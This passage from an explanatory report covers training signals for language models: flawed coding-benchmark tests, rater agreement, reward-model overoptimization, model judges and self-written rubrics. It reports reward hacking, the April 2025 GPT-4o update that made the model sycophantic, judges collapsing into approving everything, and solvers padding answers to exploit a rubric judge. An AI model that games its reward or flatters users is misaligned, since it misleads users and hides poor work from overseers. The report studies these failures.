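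### Test suites that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified shows both kinds of error. The model receives a project's code from before a bug was fixed, along with the bug report, and writes a change to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before it and should still pass.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that between 5 and 10 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, even if every problem outside the audit is sound.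 OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. By September 2026, Epoch AI had rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI looked only at problems that models tended to fail, where unfair tests are concentrated. The score alone doesn't distinguish a problem whose tests reject good solutions from a hard problem, so a loop that selects tasks near the limit of the model's ability would tend to select both.

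The tests are also too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. This figure allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, which METR estimated from their verdicts on human-written changes.

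According to daily.dev's summary of the same name, the maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to unrelated parts of the program, and failure of the change's main function. The tests were not designed to measure code quality, but the other two problems are errors that they missed.

This implies a false-acceptance rate far above 5 percent. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems, maintainers would accept 30 of those changes, and the tests reject nothing that maintainers would accept, then the tests pass 30 of the 70 changes that maintainers would refuse, or 43 percent. A model trained on every change that passed would learn from as many unacceptable changes as acceptable ones.

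METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one try and, unlike human developers, no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. The sample was also small, with four maintainers and three projects.

### What narrowing a task leaves out

Besides the science questions, DeepSeek's training material for reasoning included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes and 15,000 logic puzzles. Formal proofs and board games can also be checked exactly. In every case, a program can compare or run the result, and someone has supplied the answers, tests or rules. Reed (2026) points out in the opinion essay *The Goodhart Singularity* that code is unusual because the text is the work itself, while for most jobs written material only describes or comments on the work.

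Developers can make more tasks checkable by narrowing them, but the parts they remove then earn no reward. Guo and colleagues excluded proofs from their mathematics problems because written proofs were too hard to check, which left only problems that ask for an answer. Wei and colleagues left out written bug reports because they had no good automatic way to judge free text, so their solver was always given the exact tests to satisfy. A programmer reading a vague complaint must first work out what the correct behaviour would be.

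The parts of a model's output that go unrewarded can suffer, as they did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which no checker penalised. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, it won only 24.7 percent of comparisons. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, won 87.6 percent after further training that included human-edited examples and reward models. Its AIME score, 79.8 percent, was almost the same as R1-Zero's. Adding a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language slightly lowered performance.

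Guo and colleagues had no reward they considered dependable for writing. They relied on human annotation and used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned writing into a game with a checkable outcome. Several language models summarise the same document, but one of them, the spy, receives a version with passages missing. The models then read all the summaries and vote on which of them is the spy. The program assigned the spy role, so it can check each vote exactly. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Wang, Shi and colleagues report win rates of 75.4 percent for summaries and 77.3 percent for creative writing, well above those of earlier self-play methods.

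The exact check applies only to the voters, who earn a reward for naming the right player. A writer's reward depends on how many votes its summary receives, and so on whose summary looks worst to other models. A writer can avoid votes by writing a better summary, but perhaps also by writing one that resembles the others.

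## Why open-ended language tasks lack a clear evaluation signal

Most requests for writing or advice contain no hidden fact that a program could check, such as the spy's identity in Wang, Shi and colleagues' game. These open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers and no fixed rule for ranking them. Suppose a shop owner asks a model whether to open a second shop, and the model writes five replies. To run the loop, developers have to decide which ones to train on.

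### Advising a shop owner whether to expand

An exact checker would need a recorded answer, which nobody has. The best choice for an owner considering a second shop depends on the rent, her savings, the local competition and how much risk she can bear, and she may not have mentioned all of these. Her result won't reveal the best choice either, because if the second shop fails, nobody learns how she would have done by waiting a year.

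Developers could ask experienced judges to pick the best reply. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition with the firms' survival, employment, sales and profits three years later, and found no correlation. Machine learning did not noticeably improve on simple prediction models, and no approach predicted much. Scoring a plan differs from scoring advice, but both depend on a forecast of how the firm will do.

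Developers can avoid forecasting the results of business advice by waiting to measure them. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured such results in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, an experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners. Randomly chosen owners received a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp, and the others received business guides. Owners' questions to the assistant included how to use capital when expanding a store. Because small firms' profits fluctuate so much, the researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profits into one index and pooled four surveys over two months. Their estimates of the average effect were still indistinguishable from zero. One was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Since 640 firms were too few to show whether the advice helped on average, developers cannot use one firm's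 accounts to determine which of five replies was best.

The average also combined opposite effects. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose firms had been doing poorly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those already doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. In their earlier analysis, Otis and colleagues found that owners of weaker firms were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, while owners of stronger firms made specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. A firm's profit therefore reflects both the assistant's advice and the owner's judgement in using it.

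The qualities that make a reply good can also conflict. A reply that covers every risk is complete but hard to act on, while a short, firm recommendation is easy to act on but may be overconfident. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style among the qualities that matter in open-ended answers. Combining these into one score requires someone to decide how much weight each gets, and sensible people may disagree.

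The remaining signal is the owner's rating. It is easy to collect and arrives within seconds, but she gives it before acting on the advice. If she already wanted to expand, she may prefer a reply just because it agrees with her.

### Six requirements on a training signal

A signal good enough to train on has to do six things:

- It has to track the real goal. For the shop owner, that is how she fares after following the advice, which may have little to do with how convincing the reply sounds.
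- It has to separate good answers from better ones. As with tasks that the solver always passes, attempts that all earn the same reward provide no training signal. This happens near the top of a grading scale, where, according to *LLM-as-a-Coach*, many satisfactory answers may get the same maximum score despite real differences.
- It has to cover the range of tasks that people bring. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations for OpenAI, and even this collection leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people.
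- It has to arrive in time. With a three-year wait for business results, ten rounds of the loop would take 30 years. Simulating the market would shorten the wait, but only if a model can predict what customers will want, which critics doubt.
- It has to cost little. Professionals who compared pieces of work for Patwardhan and colleagues needed over an hour per comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts. An hour of expert time on each would come to roughly 2,700 working years.
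- It has to hold up when training pushes the model towards high scores.

Developers can test the first five requirements before training starts. They can compare the signal with careful expert verdicts on a sample of answers, time it and work out what it costs. The sixth is harder to test because it concerns answers that the model doesn't write yet. Training moves the model towards the kinds of answer that the signal overrates, such as fluent proofs with a gap, and these may have been too rare in the sample for anyone to notice. A signal that fails the sixth requirement also stops meeting the first, since its score no longer tracks the goal.

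The requirements for a good evaluation signal also conflict. Business results are hard for a model to fake, but they arrive late and are noisy. Expert review is slow and expensive. The signals that developers can apply millions of times usually come from models trained to imitate human judgement, such as reward models, or from model judges that grade against a rubric, as in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026).

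### From human choices to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a reward model from human choices and then train the language model against it.

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater or labeller, picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model to give each answer a number, R, so that the answers people picked get higher numbers than those they rejected.
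4. Reinforcement learning raises the language model's average R on new requests, where no person has rated anything.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The predicted chance that the rater picks A is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A leads by 1, and 88 percent if A leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model put A ahead by 2 and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

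Comparisons suit the second requirement because they have no maximum score. Patwardhan and colleagues used a human professional's work as the baseline, and they note that they could replace it with the work of increasingly strong models. The reward model addresses time, cost and range, since it can score millions of answers on any subject. It does this by predicting a rater's judgment, and raters disagree with one another.

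### How often raters agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, found that labellers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they chose at random. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labellers on the most difficult pairs to about 85 percent for the most proficient labellers on the easiest pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

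Expertise does not seem to raise agreement much. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study had at least four years' experience and judged work from their own occupation, and they agreed 71 percent of the time. Their tasks were much longer than a summary, so the comparison is rough. Agreement depends more on what people are judging. In *HREF* (2024), it ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 categories of instruction. In *RMB* (2024), raters agreed on 70 percent of comparisons about helpfulness and 86 percent of those about harmlessness. Agreement on general preferences was close to 80 percent in *TaP* (2025), one of the higher recent figures.

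Raters agree less often when they have more labels to choose from. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of models' social skills, three raters chose among four labels for each sample, and all three agreed on 39.18 percent of samples. Random choice would have given 6.25 percent. Including samples where only two agreed, pairs of raters chose the same label about 57 percent of the time.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, and ten judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall rate could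 easily be ten points higher or lower, but it is in the same range as agreement between different people.

An agreement rate alone doesn't show why raters differ. Suppose every pair has one better answer and each rater identifies it independently with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 71 percent when p is about 0.82. The disagreement in this case is noise, and extra raters reduce it, so the majority of three would be right 92 percent of the time. But the rate would also be 71 percent if everyone agreed on 42 percent of pairs and split evenly on the other 58 percent because they wanted different things. More raters would not settle those pairs, because people have no single shared preference about them.

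Standard reward model training assumes the first explanation. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead attributes disagreement among raters with identical instructions to how they weigh values such as safety, and proposes predicting the whole distribution of their verdicts. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which produced the reward model used in Kuba and colleagues' benchmark runs, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. The researchers doubted that one reward model could represent such diverse preferences.

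Clearer instructions help annotators agree. During the construction of *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), changes that included telling annotators to focus on major errors raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 0.63 to 0.75. The gain comes partly from narrowing the question, as when developers make a task checkable by dropping part of it. If annotators ignore small flaws, their judgments are less able to distinguish a good response from a better one.

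In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the scores of reward models and model judges matched human ratings markedly less well on pairs of similar quality and on pairs that divided the raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that ready-made reward models can also predict poorly when users have a strong preference. On such pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 models predicted users' choices only 58.8 percent of the time on average, while a small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8 percent.

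### True reward rises and then falls

An imperfect reward model may still be useful for a while, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

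Their simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To express how far this moves the output from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and it averages these over the answers that now come out. Best-of-n makes an answer at quantile u of the proxy's scores (0 is the lowest, 1 the highest) n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

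KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average true reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The first part, a·d, is what selection gains from the proxy's knowledge. The second, b·d², is the loss from the proxy's errors, and it grows faster. The slope is a − 2b·d, so the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at d = a/b. With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25:

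| d | Best of about | Gain | Loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, so developers who watch only that score see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(a − b·log d). That curve also rises and then falls, but reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same point, so d is not comparable between the two methods.

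Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, because random noise in the proxy doesn't explain it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen models do this in other experiments. With random noise alone, harder selection would still help. If the proxy's score were the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that the proxy puts 3 points above average would on average be 1.5 points better.

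Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak true reward, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies predicted little better than chance. A penalty on moving away from the starting model had the same effect on true reward as stopping training earlier. DeepSeek's use of reward models for only the last 400 steps was also a form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh ratings in k rounds during training would add b·d·log k to the reinforcement learning result, but they didn't test this.

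Gao and colleagues used a model to supply the labels, so their experiments could not capture the difference between what raters choose and what people want. Their language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on human choices, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments stand in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

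Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more rating data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest true reward developers can reach grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can at most identify the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the expected best of many random draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Developers should therefore let the model move away from its starting point only in proportion to log M, because beyond that distance they risk optimising the proxy's errors.

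Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. If the fitted curve continued, repeating the gain from this 500-fold increase in data would take another 4,000-fold increase, to about 1.2 billion comparisons. They did not use human raters or train the language model itself, so how widely the rule applies in practice is still untested.

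### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which real users' approval was a misleading training signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear to OpenAI by 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

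ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and this GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

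OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. Such trials rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they share the weakness of the new training signal and are poorly suited to revealing it. The testers' judgement was slower and harder to quantify, but it did not come from user feedback.

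The case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The account still fits the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. A thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, so the signal was useful in moderation, but it became harmful when training gave it more influence.

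### The case for learning from human judgement

People can still often tell good answers from bad ones. Raters agree far more often than chance, especially when the difference in quality is large. The training that made DeepSeek-R1 much better than R1-Zero at following open-ended instructions also included reward models and human-edited examples, though a language model judged the comparison.

Noisy ratings can still be useful for training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labels that raters gave with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. The paper's agreement rates also allow a rough check on whether disagreement was noise. Individual labellers agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them 77 percent of the time. Using the majority choice would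 have raised agreement to about 78 percent if all disagreement came from independent mistakes, and would not have raised it at all if the disagreement came entirely from pairs of summaries that divide people evenly. Most disagreement about summaries therefore seems to be noise that more ratings can average out.

Aouad and colleagues found the same robustness at a larger scale. In one set of runs, they sampled the gold model's choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. The highest true reward still grew with √(log M), though a little less regularly. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' analysis, in which noise slows learning and systematic error reverses it. However, the reversed labels were random, whereas a preference for flattering answers biases labels in a consistent direction, so collecting more ratings would only reinforce the bias in the reward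 model.

The argument for human judgement is therefore stronger for writing than for advice. A reader can see whether a summary is clear and compare it with the original. The quality of business advice depends on what happens later, which the Nigerian judges had no measurable ability to predict. Kenyan owners with stronger firms did pick useful suggestions out of the nearly two dozen that the average owner received. If owners give high ratings to the advice they choose to follow, ratings from these owners would have taught a model something useful, while ratings from owners of weaker firms would have taught it to recommend price cuts and advertising. The ratings alone wouldn't have shown which group was right.

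## Model judges, rubrics and agreement as substitute signals

Developers who cannot wait for business results or pay experts for millions of ratings can ask a language model to grade the answers. If a model could grade its own answers well, it could train on them without any outside signal. This approach assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one, as the believer in Patel's debate claims. Researchers have tested the assumption on several kinds of task, with mixed results. They have also trained models on such grades, but a rising grade is then weak evidence of progress because training directly optimizes the grade. Human ratings are better evidence, as are tests not used in training.

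### When judging is easier than generating

A judge that is often wrong can still work as a filter if it accepts a larger share of good answers than of bad ones. If it accepts a share s of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is good by s/f. The judge in the earlier calculation accepted 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, so filtering with it multiplies the odds by 9.

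*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model judge accepts good and bad responses to instructions with rules such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program can check these rules, so the researchers knew which responses were good. Their judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, accepted 47.7 percent of the responses that followed every rule and 33.8 percent of those that broke at least one, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio, if half of the responses were good before filtering, 59 percent would be good afterwards. The larger GPT-OSS-120B reached a ratio of 1.9. The smaller judge did much better when it checked one rule at a time, answering yes for 87.3 percent of the rules that a response had followed and 28.3 percent of those it had broken, a ratio of 3.1.

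Small models judge mathematical solutions poorly until they are trained to do it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on problems with known answers. One copy of each model learned to solve the problems, and another learned only to say whether its own solutions were right. They then had every copy judge solutions written by a different model, a test on which random guessing would be right half the time.

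| Model size (parameters) | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training three models to solve problems improved judging in one, worsened it in another and left it unchanged in the third. Training them only to judge also improved their problem solving. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained only to judge averaged 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 percent, against 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 percent for the copies trained to solve. The largest judge-trained model also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem. But an exact checker supplied the correct verdicts for this training, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to judge without one.

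For open-ended answers, researchers can only compare one judge with another, human or model. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-2.5-7B rank its own answers to health questions and compared the results with rankings by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. The rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When GPT-4o-mini graded with rubrics written by human experts, the correlation was 0.27. Qwen was better at telling its best answers from its worst. The answer it ranked first was at least as good as the one it ranked last in 85 percent of cases by GPT-4o-mini's ranking, and in 79 percent by the expert rubrics.

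Model judging is therefore reliable enough to help when the answers differ widely or when the judge checks one concrete point at a time. It is much less reliable when a small model assesses a whole solution, or when any model ranks answers of similar quality.

### Model judges and their biases

A model judge is a language model that receives a task, an answer and grading instructions, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Models have supplied their own feedback for several years. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) trained a model with the help of its own critiques and revisions, and *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had one model both write and grade answers.

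Some biases of model judges are unrelated to content. A judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, so Wang, Shi and colleagues show each pair to their judge in both orders, and Huang and colleagues do the same when they compare answers in pairs. Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so Huang and colleagues discard any training pair whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words.

A judge may also be too generous to its own writing. When Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini graded the same Qwen answers on the same rubric, Qwen gave the higher score in 56 percent of cases and the lower one in 23 percent. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average was 1.23 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.95. Qwen graded only its own answers, so the gap could reflect a preference for its own writing or general leniency. Dash and colleagues give a reason to expect the first. A model's mistakes as a writer and as a judge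 come from the same training, so it may be most overconfident about the answers it produces most readily.

The problem gets worse when training changes the judge as well. With a separate, fixed judge, training can raise the reward only by changing the answers, but a model that judges its own answers during training can also raise its reward by becoming more lenient. Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B this way and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether answers follow rules. Its score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 training steps, even as its verdicts on its own answers became more favorable. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up approving almost everything.

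Several changes prevented the collapse. The model graded each requirement several times, which reduced noise. It also trained as a judge, first on examples with known labels and then also on its own recent responses. The researchers penalised yes verdicts on responses that had failed overall. With all these changes, the IFEval score reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps. Setting the penalty too high lost part of the gain, apparently because it also discouraged correct yes verdicts.

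The repaired version gained 3 points and needed some labelled examples from outside. Using a separate judge worked much better. With checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, 500 steps of training raised the score to 84.2 percent when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge and 85.0 percent when GPT-OSS-120B was. Training directly on the exact checker gave 88.9 percent. With a frozen copy of Command R7B as the judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8 percent, almost exactly where it started. Freezing the judge stopped it from becoming more lenient, but its judgments provided no useful training signal.

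### Rubrics and partial credit

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with several smaller ones. For example, a hotel owner might want a description that stays under 100 words, names the nearest station and avoids the word "luxury". Under a single pass-or-fail verdict, a response that meets two of these requirements earns zero, the same as one that meets none, but under a rubric it can earn two thirds of the reward.

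Partial credit has a drawback, which we can calculate from GPT-OSS-20B's error rates. The ideal reward here is 1 for a response that meets all three requirements and 0 for any other. The table shows the average reward under a rubric of three yes-or-no items, and the average squared difference between each method's reward and the ideal. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes on different items are independent.

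| Requirements met | Ideal reward | Average rubric reward | Rubric's squared error | Single verdict's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The rubric comes closer to the ideal in every row except the near miss, where it gives an average reward of 0.68 to a response that should get zero. Dash and colleagues prove more generally that averaging more items reduces the noise but cannot remove the error from rewarding incomplete work. Averaging also helps less when mistakes occur together, as when a judge approves every item in a confident-sounding response.

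Results depend heavily on which model writes the rubric. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Command R7B reached 75.1 percent on IFEval after 200 steps using checklists it had written itself, 82.4 percent using checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 percent using the true list of rules. A more capable judge made up for part of the difference. With GPT-OSS-120B judging, Command R7B reached 81.0 percent using its own checklists.

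### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

Huang and colleagues remove the outside help by giving the model something to read. Their method, called POP, has five steps.

1. The model reads a passage, for example from a medical article, and writes a question and a reference answer.
2. Without the passage, it writes up to 32 answers to the question.
3. With the passage in view again, it writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria, copying the correct facts from the passage where there are any.
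4. It grades every answer from 0 to 2 on each criterion.
5. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. This uses Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

The last step uses only the top and bottom of the ranking, where the model's verdicts are most reliable. Including the middle would add many more wrong comparisons.

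Qwen-2.5-7B improved on tests that others had designed. On IFEval it rose from 31.8 to 36.7 percent, and its instruction-tuned version rose from 70.3 to 72.3. On HealthBench, where a model judge applies expert rubrics, the two versions rose from 26.7 to 29.6 and from 40.4 to 41.1. They gained 2.0 and 2.8 points in creative writing, also scored by a model judge. The standard errors range from about 0.1 to 1.6 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

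The rubric may explain only part of this. Fine-tuning the first version on the reference answers from step 1, without any grading, raised its IFEval score to 37.5 percent, as high as POP did, but it lowered the score on the health questions. GPT-4.1-mini checked 453 of the criteria the model had written for faults and found none in 85 percent of them. The most common fault was vagueness.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) combines self-written rubrics with a proposer and a solver. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task that requires research, such as writing a long answer, a summary or a plan. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a rubric from the same article. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information. The frozen copy then grades its answer. The proposer receives the highest reward for tasks on which the solver meets half of the criteria,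 much as in SPICE.

After three rounds, the average score on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from another developer. Training on about 9,000 curated prompts gave similar averages of 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0, respectively. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded all these answers, so the judge differed from the one used in training but was still a model. Short factual questions have known answers, which makes them a more independent test. On seven sets of them, the three models gained 7.8 to 13.8 points.

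Some of these gains come from the models learning to use the search tool in the first round. Qwen3-8B gained 3.4 of its 5.4 points after that round, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.9 of its 10.4. These later gains are a fairer measure of how much the answers improved.

### How models exploited a rubric

Kwan and colleagues also removed their safeguards one at a time, using Qwen3-8B. The first safeguard is that the frozen judge accepts a proposed task only if it relates to the article and names things the solver can look up. Without these checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still earned the middling rubric scores its reward favoured. After three rounds, the average benchmark score was 37.4, compared with 37.7 for the starting model and 43.1 for the full method.

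The second safeguard reduces the reward for answers above a set length. Without it, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge scored them more generously. The solver eventually shortened its reasoning to leave more room for the visible answer, and training broke down, with an average score of 32.8. The judge was frozen in both cases, so the solver and proposer found weaknesses that it already had, as language models did with the fixed reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

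Both weakened versions performed about as well as the full method through the second round and did worse only in the third. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have seen no reason to include either safeguard.

Kwan and colleagues then varied the size of the judge between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Changing only the model that applied the rubric moved the average by at most 0.7 points. Using the 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubric lowered the average by 2.8 points. Its criteria often left out the facts in the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could satisfy them. The criteria written by larger models required specific dates, sums of money and names.

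This may also explain why a frozen copy of the starting model worked as a judge for Kwan and colleagues but not for Dash and colleagues. In SCOPE the judge is given an article that the solver doesn't see, so it only has to check whether particular facts appear in the answer. In Dash and colleagues' experiment the judge had no information that the writer lacked. Access to the source text is probably not the whole explanation, though. When Huang and colleagues hid the passage from the model while it wrote its rubrics, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell only from 85 to 82 percent.

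### Agreement among a model's own answers

Developers can also create a substitute signal without a judge by sampling many answers to a question, treating the most common one as correct, and rewarding the attempts that reached it. Majority voting, which raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score, works because correct attempts reach the same answer, while mistaken ones often reach different answers.

Voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority of nine attempts is right 73 percent of the time, so training on it should help. If the model gives the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 27 percent of the time, and training makes the mistake more common. The attempts agree equally often in both cases, so agreement cannot show whether the majority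 is right. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards of this kind showed early promise but led to reward hacking and collapse in longer training.

Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers, and two essays almost never match word for word. Developers could reduce each reply to the shop owner to "expand" or "wait" and count the votes, but this would show only which advice the model usually gives. It would also ignore the reasons and practical steps, which may matter more to her than the verdict.

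### Filtered and unfiltered training data

Requiring repeated verdicts to agree can also make a judge stricter. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Lee and Liang gave Qwen3 models about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, without the answers. Each model writes up to eight solutions to each question and checks each solution in three stages. First it reads the solution alone, works out what question it seems to answer, and compares this with the real question. Then it checks the facts and logic, and finally whether the result is correct. It repeats each stage up to five times and keeps a solution only if every verdict is favourable.

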